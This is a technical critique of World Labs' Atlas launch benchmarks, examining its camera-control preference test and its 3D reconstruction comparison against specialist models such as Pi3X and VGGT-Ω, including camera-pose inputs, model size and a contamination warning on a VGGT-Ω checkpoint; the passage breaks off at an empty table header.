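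All five rivals received written camera instructions, but their share of the votes ranged from 25% for MiniMax H3 to 6% for Seedance 2.5. If World Labs gave them the same descriptions and images, the difference in input between Atlas and its rivals cannot explain this spread. Some video models are apparently much better than others at turning words into camera movement, and craning up when told to pan left is a failure of the model itself.

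#### Longer paths

World Labs also wrote that Atlas's advantage grows as the camera paths become more complex. Better rendering could explain this pattern, since a weak model might manage one movement and fail at three, but misunderstood text would also produce it.

Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of getting each movement wrong, and one mistake spoils the video. Its videos would then be spoiled in 30% of trials with one movement, 51% with two and about 66% with three. Atlas would win 65%, 76% and 83% of the votes by the formula above. The average is about 74%, close to the real figure for MiniMax H3, even though the two models in the example render equally well.

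The overall percentage also depends on the mix of paths. In the example, Atlas would get 83% on a test of only three-movement paths and 65% on a test of only single movements. World Labs published neither the mix nor the separate rates behind its claim. The separate rates would help buyers, because those who mostly need slow single movements may gain much less from Atlas than the overall percentages suggest.

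#### Why World Labs used text

World Labs wrote that the other models do not accept cameras as a native input, and that it chose text because that is the most common way to describe camera motions to them. Its concession about better prompting also covered "creative multimodal prompts", which combine text with other material, such as a video showing the desired movement.

This design is reasonable for a buyer. Someone choosing between Atlas and Seedance 2.5 wants to know which one will produce the shot they need. An interface that accepts exact camera positions is part of what World Labs is selling, so it makes sense to let Atlas use it in the test. If most customers of the other products type their camera instructions, the test is a decent estimate of what they would gain by switching.

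The test is weaker support for the broader statement that Atlas "outperforms recent video models at camera-controlled generation". A researcher would take this to mean that Atlas renders a given path better, and a test of that would have to give every model the same information about the path. The test also can't support the launch post's phrase "pixel-perfect camera control", because a video could win even if its camera was half a meter off the path. Automatic estimates of the camera's position would reveal such an error.

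The test also does not count the user's effort. Someone has to design a numerical path, and for a slow push toward a face, typing a sentence is much quicker. World Labs designed the paths itself and knows its own format well. A first-time user might set the camera's height wrongly or send the camera through a table, and Atlas would still follow that path.

### What the rivals could accept besides text

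At least one of the five models, Seedance 2.5, could take a camera movement in another form when World Labs published its results. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced the model on July 31, a month before the Atlas launch. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 10 video clips and 30 images as references, and it can use what ByteDance calls a clay render, a preview made with untextured 3D models. The user arranges rough shapes in a 3D program and sets their movement and the camera angles. Seedance then generates a finished video with that structure. In one of ByteDance's examples, the prompt refers to the clay render for the camera movement and to a separate image for the characters, materials and lighting.

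Seedance has to infer the camera movement from a clay render instead of receiving it as a list of positions, so the render is not native camera input. But it conveys distance, speed and timing far better than a sentence does. For the kitchen, a tester could build a few gray boxes for the table and cupboards, move a virtual camera along the path Atlas received, and give Seedance the resulting video together with the photograph. The boxes would have to match the photograph fairly well, or the two references would conflict.

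Seedance 2.5 did worst in World Labs' test, so it may have had the most to gain from a clay render. More careful text prompts might also have helped. ByteDance shows prompts that divide a 15-second shot into timed segments, with a separate camera instruction for each. World Labs mentioned only standard cinematic terms, so it is unclear whether its prompts included times. There may also have been practical obstacles. At the end of July, Seedance was available through ByteDance's apps but not yet through an API, and preparing a clay render for every trial and entering it by hand would have been a lot of work.

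MiniMax H3 has a similar feature. Runware's *MiniMax H3*, a guide from a company that hosts the model, explains how to copy a camera movement from a reference video. In its example, the camera in the reference video moves in a slow half-circle around a tree, and the user prompts H3 to repeat that path around a chrome sculpture in a plaza. Runware advises users not to describe the movement in the prompt too, because they then couldn't tell whether it came from the video or the text.

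Using text was a natural choice if World Labs wanted every model to start from the same picture, because it could not have given H3 both an exact starting image and a reference video. Runware notes that users cannot combine reference videos with a fixed first or last frame, and MiniMax lists the two functions as separate variants of the model. One variant starts or ends a video on a given image, and the other takes up to nine images and three video clips as references. In the second variant, the kitchen photograph would guide the video's appearance without fixing its opening frame, so H3 might follow the path well through a kitchen with the table in the wrong place.

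Runware's guide is undated and doesn't establish that the feature was available by September 1. *MiniMax H3*, a guide from Scenario, which also offers the model, lists a version that turns a Blender render or a rough 3D preview into a realistic video while keeping the original camera movement. That version belongs to H3 Max, which Runware lists as newer than H3, so it is probably not the model in World Labs' chart.

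World Labs said the other models, including Gemini Omni Flash, Happy Horse 1.1 and FLUX 3, lacked native camera input. A model that cannot take camera positions as input might still accept a reference video, but World Labs did not say which of the five could.

### Rivals that take the same path

World Labs said that Atlas outperforms "more specialized models" on both of its tests. The five rivals in the camera test specialize in video, but none specializes in camera control. Other models do, and researchers can give them all the same camera path.

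*Stabilizing Camera-Controlled Novel View Synthesis at Inference Time* (2026), a paper from the same month as the Atlas launch, defined each camera path once, with the same lens settings, and had every method read it from the same file. For the main comparison, the researchers used 308 random images from one public dataset and 98 from another. They also moved the camera through a 60-degree arc around the scenes in 20 fixed images and scored the results at 14 evenly spaced positions.

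One of the methods in that comparison, NVS-Solver, came out in 2025 and has public code. It uses an existing video model without changing its weights. A warping step moves the photograph's pixels to where they should appear from the new camera position, and the warped picture guides the model at every denoising step. The method can therefore follow a numerical camera path even though the model was not trained to read camera positions. Guiding the denoising steps requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester could not use this method on a model available only through an app.

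*World in World* (2026), another September paper, tested methods that recreate an existing video along a new camera path. It gave every method the same source video and path, and converted the camera positions into the format each one required. It ran each rival with its official code, released checkpoint and recommended settings, and matched the number of frames before scoring. World Labs' test began with a still image instead of a video, but the same approach would have worked there.

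World Labs could probably have added one such method to its chart next to the five video generators. Since that method also receives numbers, the comparison would have shown how much of Atlas's lead remained when both models had the same information. A research model built on an older video generator might produce uglier pictures, and few film studios would consider buying it, but the raters were supposed to judge the camera path.

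### Blinding, ties and the choice of clips

SiliconANGLE described the test as a "blind human evaluation" on launch day. In its launch post, World Labs described the raters as third-party but did not call the test blind. Third-party raters can still know which video came from Atlas, and a rater who knows that World Labs is paying for the test may lean toward Atlas in close trials.

Even with the models' names hidden, raters could learn to recognize Atlas after a few trials. Many of World Labs' demonstrations show scenes in which time stands still as the camera moves, whereas general video models often animate people and objects. A still scene also makes the camera's movement easier to see, so Atlas may have gained some votes because its scenes were still. World Labs could reduce this effect by using images where nothing would be expected to move, such as empty rooms.

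How World Labs counted ties could also change the percentages. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose Atlas's video, 20 choose the rival's and 20 see no difference. Atlas's rate would be 75% if World Labs ignored the ties, 70% if it split them evenly and 60% if it counted only outright votes for Atlas. World Labs did not say whether raters could declare a tie. If raters had to pick a winner, some of the votes were guesses, which would pull the result toward 50% and make Atlas's lead look smaller than it was.

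Clip selection could have a larger effect. These models start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different video each time. A model that follows a path in 40% of attempts will succeed at least once in four attempts 87% of the time. A tester who keeps the best of four videos from one model but the first video from another can therefore make two equally good models appear very different. Nothing suggests that World Labs did this, but it could have ruled it out by stating that it used the first output from every model.

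World Labs called the five rivals "a selection of top-performing video models" but did not explain how it chose them or publish the input images. If the images resembled the scenes in its demonstrations, with open spaces and little movement, they would suit Atlas better than images of crowds and close-ups of faces.

### The December results on novel view synthesis

A result in World Labs' technical report partly answers the objection about text. The company reports that Atlas beats previous methods "in nearly every setting" on novel view synthesis benchmarks, with many input images or only a few. Methods for this task normally receive camera positions, because they have to know which view to produce, so Atlas's native input would give it no special advantage.

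To compare the model's view with the held-back photograph, testers often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, for which higher is better:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An MSE of 0.01 gives a score of 20 decibels, and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30. Camera errors lower the score. If a model draws a brick wall perfectly but from a few centimeters too far left, the bricks don't line up with those in the photograph.

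This test is better evidence about rendering than the September votes because it compares the output with a real photograph. It is less informative when the model has only one or two input images. Suppose the held-back photograph shows a blue door that isn't in any of the inputs. A model that invents a convincing red door loses points, while one that produces a vague gray patch may lose fewer, although no user would prefer the patch.

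The December results also compare Atlas with earlier view-synthesis methods, not the video models from the September test. Beating those methods makes it more believable that Atlas follows camera positions well, but it doesn't establish how MiniMax H3 or Seedance 2.5 would have done in September with a good reference video. World Labs ran the December comparisons as well, and the final model in the report may not be the checkpoint it tested in September.

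"Nearly every setting" also means that Atlas did not come first in at least one, and World Labs does not say which in the abstract. A loss with many input photographs would matter most to someone scanning a real building, while a loss with a single photograph would be directly relevant to the camera-control test, where every trial began with one image.

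## The 3D reconstruction test against five specialist models

The second test measured how accurately Atlas recovers the shape of a scene from a few images. World Labs ran Atlas and five open-source models that specialize in this task on seven public datasets. Atlas had the lowest error on average and on six of the seven datasets, and it leads under almost any way of averaging the scores. Whether Atlas has the better method is less clear, because one rival, VGGT-Ω, is not designed to take the camera poses that Atlas received, and Atlas is probably much larger.

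### One distance per pixel

In each trial, the model received a set of images with their camera poses and predicted a 3D point for every pixel. Supplying the poses makes the task much narrower. If the lens is also known, each pixel defines a viewing ray, and the surface in that pixel must lie somewhere along it:

P = C + s × r

Here P is the point, C is the camera's position, r is the direction of the ray and s is the distance along it. The pose and lens fix C and r, so the model only has to find s.

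For a model that uses the supplied cameras, AbsRel is the average of |ŝ − s| / s over the pixels, where ŝ is the predicted distance and s is the true distance.

Atlas's average of 25.3 on the chart's scale means an error of 0.0253, or about 10 centimeters at 4 meters. That may be accurate enough to plan a robot's route through a room, but it is much too rough for ordering a kitchen countertop. A commenter in johnsutor's thread asked whether Atlas could replace photogrammetry, the established method of measuring a scene from many overlapping photographs, when accuracy matters. Nobody replied, but the average error suggests it can't yet, at least from a few images.

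A model that has to estimate the cameras itself can also get C and r wrong. If it misjudges a camera's rotation by a small angle θ, every point seen by that camera shifts sideways by about θ times its distance from the camera, so the relative error is about θ in radians. One degree is 0.0175 radians, or 17.5 on the chart's scale, and Atlas's total error is smaller than that on four of the seven datasets.

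AbsRel is a sensible choice for this task, though many researchers use a different measure. *VGG-T³* (2026) scores point maps on four of the same datasets by Chamfer distance, which matches each predicted point to the nearest true point, whichever pixel that came from. If a model places a chair 40 centimeters too far back, right against a wall, the misplaced points are close to real wall points, so the Chamfer distance is small. AbsRel instead compares them with the chair's true position. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided Chamfer distance in their *VGGT-Ω* experiments for a related reason: large surfaces such as walls and floors can dominate it. But because World Labs used AbsRel, readers cannot compare its scores with the many published Chamfer results.

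### The scores on seven datasets

The two most informative rivals are Pi3X and VGGT-Ω. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*π³*) released Pi3X in December 2025 as an upgrade of an earlier model from Shanghai AI Lab and its partners. World Labs ran it with camera poses. VGGT-Ω comes from the University of Oxford and Meta. In the table, A, B and C stand for the other three specialists, in order of their average error. All scores are AbsRel × 1,000, and lower is better.

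| Dataset | Scenes | Atlas | Pi3X, with poses | VGGT-Ω | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects on a table | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 18.2 |
| ETH3D | Buildings, rooms and outdoor areas | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 34.8 |
| KITTI | Streets seen from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 101.4 | 74.8 | 93.3 | 115.3 |
| NRGBD | Computer-generated rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 11.3 | 20.2 |
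| 7-Scenes | Small indoor spaces | 37.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 60.8 |
| ScanNet | Rooms filmed with a handheld depth sensor | 12.4 | 15.7 | 36.6 | 17.4 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Average of all seven | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 47.7 |
| Average without KITTI and ScanNet | | 20.9 | 25.0 | 23.4 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 36.3 |

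Atlas loses once, to VGGT-Ω on Tanks and Temples, where it also ties with Pi3X. Its lead over Pi3X on KITTI is only 0.2, which is effectively another tie. The launch post doesn't give the number of scenes or images per trial, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for any of these scores. Several datasets are small (7-Scenes has only seven scenes), and a different choice of frames could easily shift a score by more than 0.2.

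Every model did much worse on 7-Scenes than on NRGBD, although both datasets consist of small rooms. Part of the reason is probably the reference data. The reference distances in 7-Scenes come from an early consumer depth sensor and contain errors, while those in NRGBD come from a computer model and are exact. Even a perfect prediction would be marked wrong wherever the sensor was wrong. The sensor's errors worsen every model's score and make the differences between models look smaller.

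### How the average behaves

World Labs weighted the datasets equally, but those with large errors still affect the average most. KITTI accounts for 60.0 of the 177.0 points in Atlas's total, about a third. Cutting Atlas's error on KITTI by 5% would lower its average about as much as halving its error on NRGBD.

Street scenes are hard to reconstruct because so much of them is far away. By the parallax formula from the camera-control test, shift = f × Δx / Z, distant objects shift less between images, so the same matching error changes their estimated distance more. With two cameras one meter apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 5 meters away shifts by 140 pixels, and a one-pixel matching error changes its estimated distance by about 0.7%. At 35 meters, the shift is only 20 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by 5%. A car's camera also mostly moves forward, which produces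 even less parallax near the center of the image.

KITTI and ScanNet account for 84% of the gap between Atlas and VGGT-Ω. Without them, VGGT-Ω's average falls from 36.4 to 23.4 and it overtakes Pi3X, which has 25.0. Atlas still leads with 20.9. A company that scans buildings and doesn't need driving footage might therefore consider VGGT-Ω the closest rival, although the chart's overall average ranks it fourth of six.

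About two-thirds of Atlas's lead over Pi3X comes from ETH3D and NRGBD, where Atlas has roughly half of Pi3X's error. On KITTI, 7-Scenes and Tanks and Temples, the two models are within 4% of each other. These three datasets have the highest errors, so they have the most effect on the plain average and make the models look more alike than they are on the other four.

A geometric mean avoids this problem by averaging the ratios between two models' scores:

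G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₇)^(1/7)

Each r is the rival's error divided by Atlas's error on one dataset. By this measure, Pi3X's error is 32% higher than Atlas's, compared with 13% in the plain average. VGGT-Ω's error is 44% higher by either method. So the plain average World Labs used, if anything, understates Atlas's advantage over Pi3X, its closest rival.

Choosing different datasets from the same seven would not have helped the rivals much either. Atlas is at least as good as Pi3X on every dataset, so no weighting can put Pi3X ahead. VGGT-Ω beats Atlas in only three of the 127 possible combinations of one or more datasets: Tanks and Temples alone, or with either DTU or ETH3D. A, B and C lose to Atlas on every dataset. World Labs could still have favored Atlas by leaving out an eighth dataset, but the selection looks fairly conventional because four of the seven are standard for this task.

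### What rerunning the baselines gains and hides

World Labs said it reproduced the results of all the baselines so that every method was tested under a common and fair protocol. This is better than copying numbers from other papers because it removes differences in how the tests were set up. Two teams that use ScanNet may choose different rooms, frames and numbers of images, and reconstructing a room from ten overlapping views is much easier than reconstructing it from three.

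World Labs was also responsible for running its rivals' models well. A team knows its own model's best settings, but it can easily run someone else's at the wrong image size or with an old checkpoint without noticing. VGGT-Ω was trained on images with an area of about 512 × 512 pixels. Atlas's native format in the December report, 1280 × 720, has about 3.5 times as many pixels. If World Labs ran each model at its best image size, Atlas may have received more detailed images. If it used one size for all of them, some models ran at a size they weren't trained on.

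The scores also depend on whether the tester drops uncertain pixels. *Pi3X* outputs confidence values that users can use to filter out noise, and VGGT-Ω also estimates its uncertainty. If a model has an error of 0.02 on 90% of pixels and 0.20 on the rest, its AbsRel is 0.038, but it falls to 0.020 if the tester drops the less accurate 10% as uncertain. World Labs describes a point for each input pixel, which suggests that it kept them all, but the launch post doesn't say so.

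World Labs' results for VGGT-Ω can be partly checked, because the model's developers published AbsRel scores, where lower is better, for three of the same datasets. Multiplied by 1,000, their one-billion-parameter model scored 60 on 7-Scenes, 11 on NRGBD and 12 on ETH3D. In World Labs' rerun, it scored 45.2, 10.5 and 11.4. The two tests differ, since the developers scored depth maps instead of point maps and drew ten random frames from each scene. Still, if World Labs had badly mishandled VGGT-Ω, its rerun scores would probably be worse than the published ones. The developers' comparison did not include KITTI or ScanNet, where VGGT-Ω trailed Atlas the most. The developers also warn about contamination, which affects how much any of the model's scores can show.

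### Who received the camera poses

According to the launch post, each model received images and their camera poses. That can't be literally true of VGGT-Ω in its published form, which takes only images and predicts the cameras and a depth map for each image. A tester then combines these predictions to get 3D points.

World Labs must have adapted either the model or the scoring, and it did not explain how. It could have scored VGGT-Ω's points using the model's own cameras. A reconstruction from images alone has an arbitrary position, orientation and scale, so the tester would first have to align it with the true scene:

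P′ = a × R × P + t

Here a scales the predicted points, R rotates them and t shifts them, and the tester picks the values that bring them closest to the true points. World Labs could also have discarded the predicted cameras and placed VGGT-Ω's depth maps along the true viewing rays, again after adjusting the scale.

These methods can give different scores. If VGGT-Ω used its own cameras, errors in their position or rotation would worsen its score, and Atlas could not make those errors. With the true cameras, only its depth errors would count. The alignment might favor VGGT-Ω, because it uses the ground truth. A model that places everything 5% too far away has an AbsRel of 0.05 before rescaling and zero after. Atlas would also benefit if World Labs aligned its output.

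#### Signs of a pose disadvantage

VGGT-Ω's published camera scores give some idea of where missing poses would hurt it. Wang and colleagues measured how often the model estimated the relative rotation and movement between two images accurately to within a few degrees. On the strictest version of their 0-to-100 scale, the one-billion-parameter model scored 90.1 on NRGBD, 51.5 on ETH3D and 27.4 on 7-Scenes. In World Labs' test, VGGT-Ω beat Pi3X on NRGBD and ETH3D but lost to it on 7-Scenes. This is consistent with Pi3X gaining from the poses mainly where VGGT-Ω estimated the cameras less accurately.

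ScanNet points the same way. VGGT-Ω scored 36.6 there, against 15.7 for Pi3X, even though its training data included the ScanNet series. To see what it would take to explain the gap, suppose both models predict distance equally well and VGGT-Ω's extra error comes only from camera rotation. The sideways error is at right angles to the distance error, so the two combine roughly as

total² = distance² + rotation²

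The rotation part would then be √(36.6² − 15.7²) ≈ 33, or 1.9 degrees. That is plausible for a few views of a room that overlap little. The same calculation for KITTI gives 4.7 degrees, which seems too large for a car driving down a street. VGGT-Ω's distances were probably worse on KITTI as well.

The chart also shows the models falling into two groups on both ScanNet and KITTI, which World Labs did not comment on. Atlas, Pi3X and A scored between 12.4 and 17.4 on ScanNet and between 60.0 and 74.8 on KITTI. VGGT-Ω, B and C scored between 29.0 and 37.0 on ScanNet and between 93.3 and 115.3 on KITTI. The results might look like this if the first three used the poses and the others did not. This is only a hint, because similarities in design or training data could also produce the split.

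Several specialist models can use poses when given them. *MapAnything* (Keetha, Müller et al., 2025) and *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) both present such models. Either would have been a natural choice for this test, but neither has been confirmed as A, B or C.

#### How much poses help

Camera poses help most when the images barely overlap. If one image shows a sofa and the other only the opposite wall, a model has no shared objects to match. *OmniVGGT* (2026) gives examples from 7-Scenes, NRGBD and ETH3D in which extra inputs such as poses kept the spatial relationships accurate even when two images did not overlap.

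The effect on depth is less predictable. *Kosmo-GFM* (2026) tested one model with and without camera input on the same sparse images. Tying the depth values directly to the scale of the camera positions made depth quality worse, and letting the model predict a separate scale for each frame reduced the loss. According to the paper, the camera scores are not directly comparable, because the version with camera input has already received that information.

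World Labs could report separate scores for models that received poses and models that received only images. Atlas and Pi3X would be directly comparable in the first group. That comparison is already the fairest in the chart, and Atlas beats Pi3X by about 12% on average. The larger 31% gap between Atlas and VGGT-Ω may partly reflect different inputs.

The use of true poses also limits how well the result predicts Atlas's accuracy for customers. Someone who photographs an apartment with a phone doesn't have exact camera positions, so software has to estimate them, and any mistakes carry over into the reconstruction. Atlas's errors in ordinary use may therefore be higher than in the chart. A model that already had to estimate camera positions in the test would not have this added error.

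### Fourteen billion parameters against one

The final Atlas model, which World Labs described in December, has 14 billion parameters, while the downloadable VGGT-Ω models have about one billion. The September Atlas model may have been smaller than the final one.

Wang and colleagues trained VGGT-Ω in four sizes, from 200 million to 10 billion parameters, and the error fell steadily as the models grew. They also compared the two largest on the datasets World Labs later used. The fourth column of this table applies the larger model's percentage improvement to World Labs' score for VGGT-Ω.

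| Dataset | VGGT-Ω paper, 1 billion | VGGT-Ω paper, 10 billion | World Labs' VGGT-Ω score, adjusted to 10 billion | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Scenes | 60 | 50 | 37.7 | 37.8 |
| NRGBD | 11 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| ETH3D | 12 | 9 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

The larger VGGT-Ω would roughly match Atlas on these three datasets. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the improvement in depth maps carries over to World Labs' point maps, and because the published figures are rounded so heavily that the adjusted NRGBD score could be anywhere from about 5.9 to 7.5. It also leaves out KITTI and ScanNet, for which the 10-billion-parameter model has no published figures. Still, it suggests that model size could explain much of Atlas's lead over VGGT-Ω in ordinary rooms and buildings.

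World Labs could not have tested the larger model without its weights, and it limited its claim to open-source specialists. The claim is fair within that limit. Buyers can use it to identify the most accurate available model, but it does not show whether a general world model is a better route to 3D reconstruction than a specialist with the same resources.

The amount of training data is another difference. VGGT-Ω was trained on about 4 million scenes and sequences with 3D annotations, plus 18 million unlabeled videos. World Labs has not published an equivalent figure for Atlas.

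The computing power needed for Atlas's extra accuracy also matters to buyers, but World Labs published no speed or memory figures for the reconstruction test. VGGT-Ω can reconstruct 1,000 frames in about four minutes on one 80-gigabyte data-center chip. Atlas's native context holds 128 views, so a sequence that long would need to be split up or thinned out. A firm that processes hours of warehouse footage might reasonably accept somewhat higher errors from a smaller model that it can run on its own hardware.

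### Atlas's own training data

Atlas's scores could also be misleadingly good if its training data overlaps with the test sets. World Labs did not say in September whether it had checked for this. The launch post and the opening sections of the December report also do not name the depth datasets used for Atlas-3D, the version with extra depth training.

The worst case would be that Atlas trained on the test scenes themselves, including their measured distances. This could easily happen by accident with public benchmarks, because several datasets may contain copies or processed versions of the same recordings.

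Training on other scenes from the same dataset is a milder problem. ScanNet has separate training and test rooms, and using the training rooms is normal practice. But a model trained on hundreds of them has learned how that sensor behaves and what kinds of rooms people scanned, so it will probably do better on ScanNet's test rooms than on a factory floor. If Atlas trained on ScanNet and a rival did not, part of the difference between their scores would come from Atlas's familiarity with the dataset. VGGT-Ω lists its public training datasets, so readers can at least look for this kind of overlap. Its weak ScanNet score also shows that familiarity doesn't guarantee a good result.

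Atlas could also have been trained on photographs or videos of the test scenes, without any depth data. The benchmark images have been public for years, and a large collection from the internet could easily include some. This would probably have little effect on a depth test, since ordinary pictures do not include the correct depths. It might still have some effect, because World Labs found that training on images and video improved Atlas's later 3D predictions.

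World Labs could settle much of this by listing the depth datasets in its training data. It could also report which test scenes it searched for in the rest of that data and what it found. Until then, the ScanNet score deserves the most caution, because such models are often trained on ScanNet and Atlas did unusually well on it.

### Atlas-3D in December

In its December technical report, World Labs says that Atlas beats specialist reconstruction models after the extra depth training, a condition it did not mention in September. The September test used sparse views, but in the report's introduction World Labs claims that Atlas outperforms specialists in sparse and dense reconstruction and in explicit 3D prediction.

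The abstract and introduction give no scores for Atlas-3D and do not name the specialists it beat. An error below 25.3 would count as progress only if World Labs used the same scenes, frames, poses and scoring as in September. Comparing against different specialists could matter just as much, because Atlas's lead over the five September baselines ranged from 12% to 47%.

If image and video pretraining does improve Atlas's 3D predictions, some of the accuracy comes from the model's generality, because learning to draw a room from many angles also involves learning a lot about its shape. Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they replaced 10% of VGGT-Ω's supervised training steps with training on unlabeled video. The average point error fell from 0.073 to 0.070.

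The best way to separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of model size would be to train a one-billion-parameter Atlas-3D and test it with the same poses as Pi3X. World Labs trained a series of smaller models while developing Atlas, so it may already have a suitable model to start from.

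## The contamination warning on the VGGT-Ω baseline

VGGT-Ω was the only model that beat Atlas on any dataset in the reconstruction test. On August 18, 2026, its developers warned that the scores of the released one-billion-parameter model "may be inflated" because of contamination in an ancestor checkpoint, an earlier set of weights that the model descends from. They asked evaluators not to rely on the scores yet. World Labs launched Atlas 14 days later with VGGT-Ω in its chart. The launch post doesn't mention the warning or name the VGGT-Ω checkpoint that World Labs tested.

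If contamination improved VGGT-Ω's scores, Atlas's real lead over that model is larger than the chart shows. The developers have since retrained VGGT-Ω, and its depth scores changed only slightly on the three datasets that they and World Labs both used.

### Which checkpoint World Labs could have tested

VGGT-Ω came out in May 2026, and Wang and colleagues gave a talk on it at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The model's GitHub page, Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), lists two checkpoints from May, one with a resolution setting of 512 pixels and another with a setting of 256 that also links the model's output to text. The retrained checkpoint followed on September 8, a week after the Atlas launch.

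World Labs therefore almost certainly tested a May checkpoint, probably the 512-pixel one, since a geometry test doesn't need the link to text. But only readers who know the model's release history can work this out.

### How contamination survives further training

Developers often save time by loading the weights of an earlier checkpoint and training from there. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights like this:

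θ_new = θ_old − η × g

Here θ stands for all the weights, g is the direction that would increase the error on the current batch of training data, and η sets the size of the step. After K steps of equal size, the weights are

θ_K = θ₀ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

The final model still depends on its starting weights, θ₀. If the earlier checkpoint was trained on a test room and its measured depth, θ₀ already includes adjustments that make the model accurate in that room. Later training steps reduce the error on other data and have no particular tendency to undo those adjustments. Some will fade as the weights change, but the final model may still do better in the test room than it should, even if all the later data is uncontaminated.

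How much of the unfair advantage remains depends on how long training continues after the contaminated checkpoint. Wang and colleagues report training VGGT-Ω for 160,000 steps on data with known geometry, 50,000 on unlabeled video, and a final 30,000 on data with known geometry again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every 1,000 steps removes 1% of the remaining advantage. If the contaminated checkpoint came at the end of the first stage, about 45% of the advantage would remain after the last 80,000 steps. If it was the starting point for the whole run, about 9% would remain after all 240,000.

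The middle stage may be especially bad at removing contamination. It uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, which both start from the first stage's checkpoint. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on unlabeled video, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. The developers freeze the parts of the network that output cameras and depth, and halve the peak learning rate. If the teacher is unusually accurate in a test room because it was trained on that room earlier, the student starts with the same advantage and then learns to imitate the teacher.

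A list of training data can leave all of this out. The VGGT-Ω paper names 30 public training datasets, and none of them is among the six benchmarks on which the developers reported results. The developers also used internal datasets, which outsiders cannot check. To rule out contamination, a developer has to trace both the training data and the starting weights, then do the same for the checkpoint that supplied those weights.

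### Why rerunning the model does not remove it

World Labs reran every baseline under one protocol, but this does not correct for contamination. The rerun loads the same VGGT-Ω weights, so the score is still inflated.

The rough agreement between World Labs' scores for VGGT-Ω and the developers' own is therefore evidence that World Labs ran the model properly, but it doesn't show that the model was uncontaminated.

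A model trained on 7-Scenes can learn to reproduce the sensor errors in that dataset's reference distances. It would then score better on AbsRel than a model that recovered the room's true shape exactly.

The two real remedies are for a tester to use new scenes that no version of the model could have trained on, and for the developer to retrain the model from a clean start.

### Which way the error points

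The direction of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let b be the number of points by which contamination lowers a model's measured error. Then

true lead = measured lead + b(VGGT-Ω) − b(Atlas)

Averaged over the seven datasets, Atlas's error is 25.3 and VGGT-Ω's is 36.4, a lead of 11.1 points for Atlas. If contamination lowered VGGT-Ω's error by 2 points and left Atlas's unchanged, the true lead would be 13.1 points. The August warning concerns only VGGT-Ω. Contamination in Atlas's training data would make the measured lead too large, and World Labs did not report any check for it.

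VGGT-Ω was also at a disadvantage if it had to estimate the camera poses that Atlas received. That could make the chart overstate Atlas's lead, while contamination could make the chart understate it. On ScanNet, missing poses could explain much of VGGT-Ω's error, so they probably matter far more there than contamination.

Tanks and Temples is the dataset where contamination could change the winner. VGGT-Ω had an error of 40.2 and Atlas had 42.4, so they would tie if VGGT-Ω's error without contamination were 5.5% higher than World Labs measured. That isn't a large change, and it is a little surprising that VGGT-Ω won at all if it had no camera poses. But VGGT-Ω may be good at large buildings, and the difference is small enough that choosing other frames might reverse it.

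A simpler check is to delete the VGGT-Ω column. Atlas then comes first on six datasets and ties with Pi3X on Tanks and Temples, because its only loss was to VGGT-Ω. World Labs' claim that Atlas outperforms the best open-source specialists depends mainly on the comparison with Pi3X, which has the lowest average error of the five. The August warning does not concern that comparison.

### What the omission cost readers

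World Labs most likely overlooked the warning. It had little reason to hide it, since mentioning it would have made Atlas's lead look safer, and dropping VGGT-Ω would have removed the one loss from the chart. The company may have finished its tests before August 18 and never looked at the model's page again.

The omission mainly hurts readers who use the VGGT-Ω scores for something other than judging Atlas. For example, a surveying firm that wants a free model for scanning buildings might prefer VGGT-Ω to Pi3X because its average error is lower when KITTI and ScanNet are excluded. That advantage would disappear if VGGT-Ω's errors were about 7% higher without contamination. The firm might still choose VGGT-Ω, but it would want to know that the model's developers had told people not to trust its benchmark results.

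Similarly, a researcher developing a new reconstruction model might treat 40.2 on Tanks and Temples as the score to beat and abandon a good idea because it scored 41.

World Labs described its protocol as fair, so readers would reasonably assume that it knew of no special problem with any baseline. One line under the chart giving the date of the VGGT-Ω checkpoint and mentioning the warning would have been enough.

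### The retrained checkpoint

On September 8, three weeks after the warning, the developers released the training code and a checkpoint from an additional training run. They said these would help validate reproducibility and address "a potential concern with the original checkpoint". They named the new checkpoint as the reference for future comparisons on the benchmarks in their paper.

The GitHub page, in a version that includes news up to September 10, no longer shows the August notice. Instead, the download table describes the May checkpoint as "Recommended for in-the-wild applications, no benchmarking." This advice is consistent because training on a test room makes a score misleading without making the model worse at reconstructing other places. The May checkpoint also works at a higher resolution than the retrained one, which has a setting of 416 pixels. For images of the same shape,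 the retrained checkpoint uses about a third fewer pixels, so a user who cares about fine detail may well prefer the May one.

On September 9 and 10, the developers added tools for preparing training data and published lists of the individual sequences they had used from eight datasets. Researchers can search these lists for a particular recording, so they are much more useful than dataset names for finding contamination. But the lists cover only part of the training data. The developers also obtained 800,000 sequences with camera and depth annotations from about 40 million internal videos, and outsiders cannot inspect those.

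With the training code, another laboratory could repeat the whole process from a clean start, but few could afford to, since the original training used 128 high-end data-center chips.

### The scores before and after

Wang and colleagues updated their paper on October 27. A caption in the new version refers readers to GitHub for details of the changed results, which most likely come from the retrained checkpoint. The table below compares the one-billion-parameter model's scores in the CVPR and October versions. The two camera columns give the camera score, from 0 to 100, at a strict threshold of 3 degrees and a loose one of 30. The next column is the percentage of depth predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true value. The last is AbsRel × 1,000, the only column in which lower is better.

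| Benchmark | Camera, 3° | Camera, 30° | Depth within 1.25× | AbsRel × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
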